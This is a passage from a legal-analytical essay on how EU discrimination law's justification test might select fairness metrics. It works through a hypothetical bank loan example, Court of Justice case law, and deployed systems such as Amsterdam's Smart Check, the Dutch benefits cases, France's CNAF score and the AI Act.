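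For small or well-secured loans, they suggest 0.5 for calibration, 0.35 for balance among people who would repay and 0.15 for balance among people who would default. They argue that a default does limited damage in such cases, while a wrongful refusal may cost the applicant more. For large loans with little security, balance among people who would default should count for more than balance among people who would repay. (A bank that copied these weights would need to check its labels. In the simulation, "positive" means creditworthy, but in the legal discussion it means that the bank refuses the loan.)

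These are good reasons for ranking one criterion above another, and a court could reject a bank's weights if the bank had no such reasons. But they do not explain why a weight should be 0.35 rather than 0.3 or 0.4, and a difference of 0.05 can change a lending decision. If the bank moved that much weight from calibration to balance among people who would default, the applicant at the 40th percentile would score 0.552 instead of 0.546 and would get the loan.

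## Limits on how a metric may be met

Once a bank has chosen a metric, the simplest way to satisfy it is to give each group its own cut-off. Policies 2 and 3 do this, which may make both unlawful even if they pass the justification test.

Middle-band applicants in both groups each have a 50 per cent chance of repaying. Those in group B have a 60 per cent chance of a loan under Policy 2 and are certain to get one under Policy 3, but those in group A get no loan under either policy. If the groups differ in ethnic origin, a middle-band applicant from group A can claim direct discrimination, because the ban also protects members of the better-off group.

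The justification defence exists only for indirect discrimination, so the bank cannot rely on the argument that equal true positive rates are a legitimate aim and that nothing milder would achieve them. *Algorithmic discrimination* (Kelly-Lyth, 2025) lists only one exception for direct discrimination, which applies when a characteristic is a genuine requirement of a job and so does not help a lender. FAIM has the same problem as Policies 2 and 3 because it converts scores differently for each group. The bank's best argument is probably that its policy is positive action.

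### Positive action

Positive action means measures that redress past discrimination against a group, from training programmes to quotas. The Court of Justice treats quotas strictly.

Eckhard Kalanke and Heike Glißmann both applied to become a section manager in Bremen's parks department. A conciliation board considered them equally qualified and decided in Glißmann's favour, because Bremen's equality law gave women automatic priority in any pay bracket where they made up less than half of the staff. In *Kalanke v Bremen* (1995), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this rule discriminated on grounds of sex. The directive then in force allowed measures to promote equal opportunity, but the court said that "absolute and unconditional priority" for women went beyond that exception.

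Two years later, in *Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted a more flexible rule. Hellmut Marschall, a teacher, was competing for promotion with an equally qualified woman. The state's law gave women priority unless reasons specific to an individual man tilted the balance in his favour. The court observed that employers tend to promote men over equally qualified women, partly because they fear that women will interrupt their careers. A preference for women could counteract this if each man was assessed objectively, on criteria that did not discriminate against women, and the assessment could override the preference.

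Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Neutrality Fallacy*, also discuss *Abrahamsson*, where the Court rejected a university's policy of hiring sufficiently qualified women over better-qualified men. They conclude that a preference can only break ties, must allow for individual circumstances and must be proportionate. Very few algorithmic interventions would meet all three conditions.

If the bank's score is a fair measure of creditworthiness, Policy 2 only breaks ties, because it prefers group B among people with the same score. But it leaves no room for individual circumstances, because it refuses every middle-band applicant in group A. The bank could ask a loan officer to review those 160 people and approve any with a good case. The policy that satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity would be harder to fix. It lends to 120 low-band applicants in group B while refusing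 middle-band applicants in group A, much like the university in *Abrahamsson*.

Ties are also harder to identify when scores are more detailed. *The Neutrality Fallacy* asks whether a woman who scores 0.90 and a man who scores 0.92 are equally qualified. An employer could treat any difference of up to 0.05 as a tie, but a judge may find it hard to tell whether that margin is right.

Even a flexible preference may lack a legal basis. The directives allow member states to adopt positive action but don't require it, and some national laws on positive action don't cover private companies. If a claimant from group B challenges Policy 1, a court could therefore find it disproportionate but have no power to make the bank adopt Policy 2, because national law may at most permit that policy.

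### Test-Achats and accurate statistics

A company might instead argue that it should be allowed to use a protected characteristic because doing so improves predictions. Insurers used this argument to justify charging men and women different premiums. Directive 2004/113 generally banned the practice but allowed member states to permit proportionate differences where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used this exception for life assurance, and the consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged the Belgian law.

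In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, Kokott (2010) advised the Court to strike down the exception. Women live longer on average and men cause more serious accidents, but work, diet and other habits also affect these risks. Sex is easier to record than those factors, but Kokott thought that insurers could not use it as a substitute for them. Kokott added that the Court did not appear to have ever accepted statistics alone as a justification for direct discrimination.

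In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union reached the same result on narrower grounds. It held that an exception with no time limit worked against the directive's purpose of introducing unisex premiums. The exception became invalid on 21 December 2012.

The ruling can prevent a company from satisfying a metric in the most obvious way. Suppose a motor insurer has equal numbers of male and female customers and knows nothing except their sex that predicts claims. Men's claims average €500 a year and women's average €300. Premiums of €500 and €300 would match each sex's average claims, much as a calibrated credit score matches each group's repayment rate. But the insurer has to charge everyone €400, which overcharges women by €100 and undercharges men by the same amount.

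Policies 2 and 3 are harder to defend on this basis than the insurers' premiums were. The insurers at least had data linking sex to claims, but in the loan example an applicant's group predicts nothing once the bank knows the score band.

### When a proxy counts as the characteristic itself

Removing group membership from a system doesn't always prevent direct discrimination, because the system may still use a proxy inseparable from membership, as pregnancy was from sex in *Dekker*.

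Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, propose two questions for finding the clearest cases in an algorithm:

1. Does the system contain a criterion, or a combination of criteria, that is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic?
2. Does that criterion have a significant influence on the worse treatment of the person complaining?

Both answers must be yes. For example, photographs may reveal people's skin colour without a facial recognition model using that information to their disadvantage.

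Courts have not settled how closely a criterion must be linked to a protected characteristic for its use to be direct discrimination. British judges require everyone disadvantaged by the criterion to belong to the protected group. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. This was direct discrimination because only men could lose out. The Court of Justice seems to accept a looser link. In *WABE*, it said that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief could be direct religious discrimination, even though some people wear such signs for political reasons.

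*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* suggests that the criterion must apply to the person because of the protected characteristic, and that a statistical link between the two is not enough. It illustrates this with the Adult dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The category "husband" contains 19,715 men and one woman, and "wife" contains 2,328 women and three men. These words are defined by sex, so the link is almost certainly close enough. All 23 people whose native country is Laos are listed as Asian or Pacific Islander, but a court would be less likely to accept that link.

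Part of the reason is the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling on a car loan in *Jyske Finans A/S v Ligebehandlingsnævnet* (2017). Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, applied for the loan with his Danish-born partner. The lender asked only Huskic for a copy of his passport or residence permit, because his driving licence showed he was born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. A Danish equality board awarded him compensation for indirect discrimination, but a district court thought the discrimination was direct.

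The Court of Justice found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. It said that a person's country of birth does not establish their ethnic origin, and that indirect discrimination requires a disadvantage to people of a particular ethnic origin. The lender therefore did not have to justify its practice.

The 2025 ruling on Danish public housing makes *Jyske Finans* a less reliable defence. The Court of Justice of the European Union said that a criterion covering several ethnic origins can still be inseparably linked to ethnic origin, and that a law's preparatory documents can help prove this. Indirect discrimination can also exist when the disadvantage affects more than one ethnic origin. A bank that lowered credit scores for people born in "non-Western" countries would be taking a considerable legal risk.

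In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue more broadly that direct discrimination could cover many algorithms that lawyers usually assess as indirect discrimination. Besides inseparable proxies, they point to decisions that depend on prejudice, including unconscious prejudice. A hiring model trained on biased recruiters' choices might automate that prejudice. But in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, the three and Weerts acknowledge that judges have no clear test of prejudice that would also work for a machine.

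Gerards and Xenidis (2021), in *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, explain that courts may nevertheless prefer to treat such cases as indirect discrimination because it is difficult to trace how an opaque system uses a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination could therefore become a "refuge", and they worry that companies would then get the open-ended justification defence by default.

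The classification determines whether the justification test can help choose a metric. Suppose the bank's score relied heavily on an input inseparable from ethnic origin, and this lowered group B's scores. Policy 1 could then be unlawful even if it had a legitimate aim and no milder policy would work. The bank would have to remove the input, and the court would not compare the fairness metrics.

### Levelling down

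The bank could also meet demographic parity by cutting group A's approval rate to 50 per cent. It would then refuse 300 high-band applicants, 270 of whom would repay, and would approve no additional applicants from group B.

Weerts and colleagues noted in 2023 that some fairness algorithms level down in this way, despite *Milkova* and *Cresco*. However, the *Milkova* rule is temporary and applies only where there is a valid point of reference. It probably would not stop a bank from tightening its lending rules for everyone after a recession.

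But reducing only group A's approval rate is direct discrimination against group A, so a court could reject the policy without relying on the cases about levelling down.

### Group-blind methods

A group-blind policy, which applies the same rule to everyone, makes the metrics very expensive to satisfy with the bank's existing score. To equalise true positive rates, the bank would have to give high-band and middle-band applicants the same chance of a loan. To equalise approval rates without favouring lower bands over higher ones, it would have to give all three bands the same chance. The table compares these options with the policies that use a person's group.

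| Method | Does the decision depend on the applicant's group? | Result | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 2 | Yes | Equal opportunity | 38,000 |
| Policy 3 | Yes | Demographic parity | 20,000 |
| Cut group A's approval rate to 50% | Yes | Demographic parity and predictive parity | 50,000 |
| Approve the high and middle bands in both groups | No | Equal opportunity | −4,000 |
| Lend to a random half of each band in both groups | No | Demographic parity and equalised odds | −50,000 |
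| Add rent records | No | Predictive parity, and a gap of 1.5 points in true positive rates | 76,500 before the cost of the records |

Rent records avoid the problem of direct discrimination because the bank still uses one rule for everybody.

A different label can also help. *The Neutrality Fallacy* gives the example of a model that allocates healthcare by predicting how much a patient will cost. If discrimination limits a group's access to care, its members cost less than equally ill people in other groups, and the model underestimates their needs. A developer could check for this using the number of chronic conditions each patient has, and choose a label that measures illness better.

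The bank could do something similar if it had charged group B higher interest in the past. It could record whether people paid at least as much as a standard-rate loan would have required, instead of whether they repaid in full. The label would be defined the same way for everyone, though the bank would still need data on people's groups to check the results.

Lawyers disagree more about changes to training. Developers can use group membership during training and withhold it when the model makes decisions. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) argues that EU law makes such methods easier to justify than changing the results of a finished model. It bases this on the contrast between *Marschall* and *Badeck*. In *Badeck*, the Court allowed a minimum percentage of women linked to their share of graduates in each discipline. The paper also warns that changes before or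 during training can harm the better-off group more than intended.

*The Neutrality Fallacy* puts less weight on when the change happens. If base rates differ, any method that optimises for demographic parity or equalised odds has to skew decisions, which creates "hidden" quotas. In the loan example, temporary contracts are more common in group B, so a model trained to equalise approval rates might learn to add points for them. This would favour group B even though group membership is not an input to the model. If the bank had chosen this method specifically to favour group B, a court might still conclude that it was treating people differently because of their ethnic origin.

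*The Neutrality Fallacy* also argues that many interventions are not positive action. If the data or the model underestimates a group, correcting the error prevents discrimination and gives nobody a preference. The dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute said that this would not be preferential treatment, and that Breeze had a duty to act. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* says that companies must generally be able to change biased scores, since the limits on positive action would otherwise force them to discriminate.

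This argument still limits how companies may use group membership. *The Neutrality Fallacy* argues that a medical model could lawfully consider a patient's sex if heart disease presents differently in women and nobody is worse off as a result. Adding a fixed number of points for belonging to a group would be much harder to defend unless membership was causally connected to the outcome.

The bank would have difficulty presenting Policy 2 as a correction because middle-band applicants repay equally often in both groups. It would need evidence from outside its own records that its measure of repayment understates the creditworthiness of people in group B.

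## How the test has been applied to deployed systems

Regulators, equality bodies and city officials have had to judge real systems that sort people in ways similar to the imaginary bank in the loan example. Most of these systems are used to detect fraud or overpaid benefits, so a positive result is bad for the person flagged, and a false positive is someone whom officials investigate without cause.

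Four things matter in each case: which disparity was measured, what the system was for, what alternatives could have served that purpose, and whether anyone chose a fairness metric and gave reasons for the choice.

### Four Dutch cases

The best-known case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

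The tax administration used a model that scored applications for risk, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory. The administration had a legitimate reason to check whether foreign applicants were entitled to the benefit, but entitlement depended on lawful residence, so it could have used that instead of nationality.

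This is the necessity test in its simplest form, although the authority was applying data protection law rather than the equality directives. The authority compared two inputs and found, without needing to compare error rates, that one served the aim with less discrimination.

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used a risk profile to decide which students to check for wrongly claiming the higher grant for living away from home. The profile used a student's age, type of education and distance from their parents' address. Audits found that it disproportionately selected students with a migration background. In 2024 the government accepted that this was indirect discrimination, apologised, and promised to repay about €61 million to more than 10,000 students. The disparity was in selection rates, which demographic parity also compares.

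The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings are not binding, has dealt with two other systems. In the first case, a Black student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam said that exam-proctoring software had trouble detecting her face unless she shone a lamp on it. In an interim ruling in December 2022, the institute found enough evidence to presume discrimination, so the university had to prove otherwise. It did so with login records, which indicated that she had had no more trouble than other students. In October 2023 the institute ruled that the university had not discriminated against her through the software, but had done so in how it handled her complaint.

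The second case concerned job advertisements on Facebook. In February 2025 the institute found that Meta's algorithm discriminated by sex, for example by showing advertisements for receptionists mostly to women, and that Meta had not justified this.

The two cases involved different kinds of disparity. The student complained about errors, and everyone could agree on the correct result because there was a face in front of the camera. The case against Meta was about who saw the advertisements, so nobody had to judge which users would have made good receptionists. The institute could use whichever comparison fitted each complaint.

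### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam is the most useful case for the argument that the justification test can select a fairness metric, because its officials chose one before they put their system into use. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applications. The city later gave journalists the code, several versions of the model and results for different groups, which they analysed in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

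Caseworkers normally decide which applications are suspicious enough to send to the city's investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of investigations, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

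Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses they had on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and the designers tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. If an application scored above 0.56, the model flagged it as "investigation-worthy". An employee then checked whether it needed investigating, a second employee investigated it and a third made the final decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms.

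The label "investigation-worthy" is much less objective than "repaid the loan" because it records what past investigators thought. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

#### The choice of metric

The figures below, from Lighthouse Reports, are for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
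| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |
| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |

The first row corresponds to demographic parity, the second to predictive parity, and the fourth to one of the two conditions of equalised odds. The city chose the third, the false positive share, which is not among the standard metrics. It wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups because those investigations do harm. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it considered too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the predictions instead of the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

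These are good reasons, and a lawyer would recognise them. They concern the harm a mistake causes and who bears it, and a court considers similar questions when it assesses proportionality in the narrow sense. They also count against demographic parity, which treats a justified investigation as the same burden as an unjustified one.

But they don't explain why the city preferred the false positive share to the false positive rate, which also measures wrongful investigations. The two are related as follows, where p is the share of a group's applications that are worth investigating:

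False positive share = (1 − p) × false positive rate

The figures in the table imply that p was about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch figure of 13.7 per cent, the overall burden on the two groups would have been equal. The false positive rate, however, would still have been 34 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 26 per cent for Dutch ones. A non-Dutch applicant whose papers were in order could still complain that they were more likely to be investigated than a Dutch applicant in the same position.

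A practical argument for the city's choice is that the false positive share requires less data. To calculate it, officials need to know only what happened to the applications that the model flagged. For the false positive rate, they also need to know how many unflagged applications were fine, and nobody investigates them thoroughly. This is a sensible reason to prefer the false positive share, but it is based on the available data rather than on any legal principle.

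The bank in the loan example could also satisfy Amsterdam's metric by approving 140 of group B's 300 middle-band applicants. It would then wrongly refuse 8 per cent of all applicants in each group. This policy falls between Policy 1, which approves none of the 300, and Policy 2, which approves 180. So a court that agreed with Amsterdam about the harm of mistakes could still arrive at either of two lending policies, depending on whether it divided the mistakes by all applicants or only by the creditworthy ones.

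#### Reweighting the data

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, without any consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. Men were 14 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

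Unusually, the city ran the same test on its caseworkers. They were also biased, but in the opposite direction: they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The city reweighted the training data to correct the model. Suppose the data contained 100 people with a Western nationality, of whom 40 were investigation-worthy, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, of whom 60 were. The developers could count each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as about 0.83. Among the people who were not investigation-worthy, they could count each Western person as about 0.83 and each non-Western person as 1.25. Each group would then have a weighted total of 50 people who were investigation-worthy and 50 who weren't, so the model would be less likely to associate features common among non-Western applicants with being investigation-worthy.

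After reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants initially had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But reweighting equalises the base rates only in the training data, so the other metrics can still conflict. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially.

It is impossible to equalise all the metrics exactly when the true rates differ, but a better model can shrink several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in describing this trade-off as mathematically guaranteed. In the loan example, adding rent records narrowed the gaps in approval rates and true positive rates, and cut the gap in the share of refusals that are mistakes from 10 points to 2.4. Amsterdam instead reweighted its existing data, which is much more likely to force a trade-off.

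The city also had to choose which groups to compare. It corrected for nationality but did not correct the bias against men. Full-time parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged than other people, and reweighting increased the difference. The city told the journalists that it had not considered whether applicants had children in its bias analysis.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had similarly warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. His warning is a practical version of Smola and Smola's theorem that no finite list of criteria covers every difference between groups.

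#### The pilot

In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. (Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the City of Amsterdam says April to July.) Bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

The model also failed to achieve its main purpose, which was to reduce the number of investigations. It flagged more people than before and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. One likely reason is that more than half of the cases in the training data were labelled investigation-worthy, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of applicants. The city could have flagged fewer people by raising the cut-off above 0.56. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

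Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men. A 22 per cent relative difference would then mean 80 men and about 98 women, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. If the model wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the men, the same relative difference would be very unlikely to occur by chance. A city that commits to a metric in advance should therefore also decide how much data it needs before acting on the result.

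Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm that the pilot had shown to be heavily biased. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the system was not discriminating. He and others on the team had wanted about another year to improve it. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

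#### What a court might have done

No court ruled on Smart Check, but the pilot produced most of the evidence a court would have needed. If the figures were reliable, women were at a disadvantage. Preventing wrongful payments and bothering fewer honest people were both legitimate aims. The city had also measured the obvious alternative, which was to keep using caseworkers.

The pilot's results would have made it hard for the city to show that the model was suitable. A court can reject a system that is supposed to reduce investigations but increases them without finding problems more reliably, for the same reason the Federal Labour Court rejected Bilka's pension rule. Such a court wouldn't have to decide whether the false positive share was the right metric.

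Before the pilot, the same test would probably have favoured Smart Check, because the reweighted model seemed both more accurate and less biased than the caseworkers. The City of Amsterdam argued this in its register entry, under the headings of equivalence, effectiveness and proportionality. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still presents greater accuracy and less bias as advantages of the new approach. Lord Nicholls warned in *Seymour-Smith* that a government measure can lose its justification over time, and a justification based on test results can fail quickly once a system is used on real applicants.

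The Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, objected to using the system at all, so no choice of metric would have satisfied it. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment should stop. It thought that scoring every applicant was "disproportionate" because only about 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent. The judges in *CHEZ* had a similar concern about a measure that covered a whole district when most residents had apparently done nothing wrong. The city could reply that somebody already screens every application. Until 2007 it also visited every applicant at home.

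After ending the pilot, the city went back to caseworkers, who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this return to caseworkers "a bit like no decision". The ban on indirect discrimination covers the caseworkers' practices as well as the model, so the city would have to justify those practices too if an applicant challenged them.

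### The French family-benefit score

France's national family benefits fund, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), scores households on the risk that it has overpaid them. Inspectors receive lists of the highest-scoring households, ranked by score. In October 2024 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul CNAF's refusal to withdraw the system.

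More organisations have since joined the case, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), which also called on the Conseil d'État to refer it to the Court of Justice. CNAF began using a new model in January 2026 and published its source code. The two sides were still exchanging arguments in February 2026, when the claimants filed La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026).

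#### Which disparity

The claimants rely on a study by CNAF's own statisticians, which compares each group's share of the top 5 per cent of scores with its share of all recipient households. They say that people on several benefits for low-income households and people who receive an allowance for a disabled child are over-represented in the top 5 per cent. The comparison doesn't depend on whether the households had really been overpaid. CNAF replied that its study was not reliable or significant as evidence. The claimants point out that the study covered every recipient in 2024, so sampling error can't explain the result.

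CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of a working group of its ethics committee, gives more detailed figures for single parents. Long-lasting overpayments occur in 31 per cent of single parents' files, compared with 18 per cent of all files. The first row of the table below is an estimate based on these rates and on single parents' share of overpayments.

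| | Single parents' share |
|---|---|
| All recipient households | About 16% |
| Long and large overpayments | 27% |
| Top 5% of scores, old model | 43% |
| Top 1% of scores, old model | 49% |

Single parents are heavily over-represented among the high scores compared with their share of all households. CNAF can explain part of this by their higher rate of overpayments, but single parents make up 43 per cent of the top scores and only 27 per cent of the overpayments.

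Even that difference doesn't prove that the score is inaccurate for single parents. A ranking picks out the most extreme cases, so a group with a fairly high average risk can make up a very large share of the top. Group-B applicants in the loan example are over-represented among refusals for a similar reason. Comparing how often inspections find overpayments among high-scoring single parents and other high-scoring households would help show whether the score is accurate. The working group asked for data on the checks that inspectors make with the new model, since CNAF's figures describe only the model's scores.

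The minutes also contain an example of how a disparity measure can improve while more people bear the burden. If CNAF checked the top 1 per cent of 13.8 million households, about half of those checked would be single parents. If it checked the top 5 per cent, their share would fall to between 40 and 43 per cent, but the number of single parents checked would rise from about 69,000 to between 276,000 and 297,000. A court that looked only at group shares would think that CNAF had reduced the disparity.

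#### Aim and alternatives

CNAF's aim of finding overpayments is probably legitimate, but the two sides disagree about the means. In its defence, as quoted by La Quadrature du Net, CNAF says that its targeting is bound to affect low-income households more than better-off ones. It adds that choosing households at random, or those with the largest payments, would put a different pressure on certain groups. The claimants argue that the system is discriminatory because it is built to target low-income households.

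This part of the case depends on French law, which, unlike the main EU equality directives, protects people from discrimination based on economic vulnerability. The claimants also rely on EU law on ethnic discrimination and on equal treatment of women and men in social security. They argue that targeting single parents is sex discrimination.

CNAF's working group also considered random checks. Because most of the benefits depend on income, the group thought any score would inevitably reflect a household's economic situation. The only alternative it saw was to give every household the same chance of a check, which would mean abandoning targeting.

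That seems premature, because there are other ways to build a score. The model predicts overpayments above €600, and the working group asked how the results would change if the threshold were €1,000. CNAF could not tell without building a completely new model, which it considered a disproportionate amount of work. As Black and colleagues point out, changing what a model predicts can reduce a disparity. The higher threshold might not help single parents, but CNAF has to prove necessity, which will be harder if it has not tried the alternative.

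CNAF also faces a dilemma over how much the score matters. It denies that the score amounts to an automated decision, which EU data protection law restricts. In support, the minutes record that inspectors did not check 37 per cent of the highest-scoring files under the old model within 12 months. The claimants reply that if the score had no significant effect on who gets checked, it would not be a suitable or necessary way to choose whom to check. They also cite the minutes, which record that inspectors check nearly all the files in the top 1 per cent of scores.

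#### The claim of direct discrimination

The claimants argue that the system also discriminates directly, because some of its inputs concern protected characteristics. Each input has an odds ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the odds of an overpayment in the model. A protected characteristic with a ratio above 1 raises a household's score. CNAF answers that it needs these facts to calculate benefits. The claimants reply that needing a fact to calculate benefits doesn't justify using it to decide whom to investigate, and they seem to be right.

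CNAF's working group concluded that the new model does not discriminate directly against single parents. The disputed input describes the employment of the claimant and any partner. Its largest category, which includes 98 per cent of single parents, has an odds ratio of 1. But the group found the categories unintuitive and advised CNAF to explain or change them. It also recommended repeating the analysis for nationality and disability.

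CNAF has measured disparities and discussed their causes, but the working group's minutes do not specify a fairness metric that the model must satisfy. If the claimants win, the Conseil d'État could simply require CNAF to withdraw the system.

### How often the test led to a metric

Four of these six cases led to an official finding or admission about the system itself. The data protection authority rejected nationality as an input to the childcare benefits model, the Dutch government accepted that DUO's profile was indirectly discriminatory, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled against Meta. In the proctoring case, the university successfully defended its software. Amsterdam stopped its pilot without a ruling, and the French case was still open in February 2026.

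The reasoning ruled out a system or an input three times, and none of these outcomes depended on choosing between equalised odds, predictive parity and demographic parity. The authority came closest to selecting something in the childcare case, but it selected an input, lawful residence, rather than a metric. A model that used lawful residence could still satisfy or violate any of the three metrics.

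Only Amsterdam chose a metric and explained why. Its reasons resembled legal ones, but they were equally consistent with choosing the false positive rate, and officials gave them while designing the system, not while defending it in court.

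## Who chooses the metric before deployment: the AI Act and technical standards

Amsterdam chose its metric before the pilot, and most organisations that deploy AI will have to choose just as early, for every group that their system might put at a disadvantage. A court applies the justification test later, after somebody complains.

### What changes when the choice comes first

Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that indirect discrimination under the directives includes a disadvantage that a practice "would" cause, so an auditor can look for it before anyone suffers harm. But the bank in the loan example would be deciding under worse conditions than a judge.

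Anyone choosing a metric before deployment would have to rely on forecasts. The bank expects half of the middle band to repay, which is why Policy 2 costs it 27,000. If 70 per cent repaid, the average loss on each of these loans would fall from 150 to 50, and Policy 2 would cost only 9,000. A judge weighing the bank's loss against the harm to group B would want to know which repayment rate was right, but the bank can't find out without lending to some applicants in the middle band.

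There would also be nobody to argue against the bank's choice of metric. Weber von Hartz sued Bilka, so Bilka had to prove that it needed full-time staff. But when the bank's managers choose a metric, there may be nobody from group B present to ask whether they have considered rent records. The managers also have a financial reason to find predictive parity convincing, since Policy 1 is the most profitable of the three original policies.

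A court can usually focus on the characteristic the claimant raises, but the bank has to consider ethnic origin and sex together. Amsterdam corrected its model for nationality, but in the pilot the model wrongly flagged women more often than men.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is largely a product safety law. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" ones, including those for recruitment and credit scoring. Most of the duties fall on the provider that builds the system, and some fall on the deployer that uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit scoring system is both provider and deployer.

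| Provision | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10(2)(f) | The provider examines its training, validation and test data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law" | What counts as bias and how to measure it |
| Article 10(2)(g) | The provider takes "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases | Which measures are appropriate |
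| Annex IV(2)(g) | The provider documents the metrics it used to measure accuracy, compliance and "potentially discriminatory impacts" | Which metrics to use |
| Article 15(4) | If a system keeps learning after deployment, the provider reduces the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs | When an output is biased |
| Article 27 | Certain deployers assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before using it | How to compare groups, and how large a gap is acceptable |

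None of these provisions specifies a fairness metric. Grazioso and colleagues conclude that the Act leaves the choice to providers, standards bodies and the interpretation of discrimination law.

Article 10 is the main provision on bias, but it covers a system's data rather than its decisions (Meding, 2025, *It's complicated*). The bank's three policies all use the same data, so if the bank's records are accurate and representative, the records pass the Article 10 check whichever policy the bank adopts. If the bank had charged group B higher interest in the past, the check might still reveal that the repayment labels understate how creditworthy group B is.

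The reference to prohibited discrimination doesn't settle the choice of metric either. Indirect discrimination is prohibited only if it lacks an objective justification, so a provider that wants to know which biases matter has to apply the same justification test.

Annex IV comes closer to requiring reasons, because the provider must also describe why its performance metrics are appropriate for the system. A bank could probably meet that requirement by writing that predictive parity suits a lender that wants to limit defaults, but it could justify equal opportunity just as plausibly.

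Article 15(4) concerns feedback loops. If a credit score updates itself using only the loans the bank approves, it may never correct a low estimate for people the bank refuses. The provision doesn't apply to a score that stops learning once it is in use.

Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and lenders that assess people's creditworthiness, although Meding describes it as a duty for public bodies only. The bank would have to describe how it will use the score, whom the score could harm, how people will oversee it, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong.

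The European Commission announced a draft questionnaire for this purpose on 16 November 2026 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, with comments open until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to send their results to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, and update their answers if the facts change.

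### The 2026 amendments

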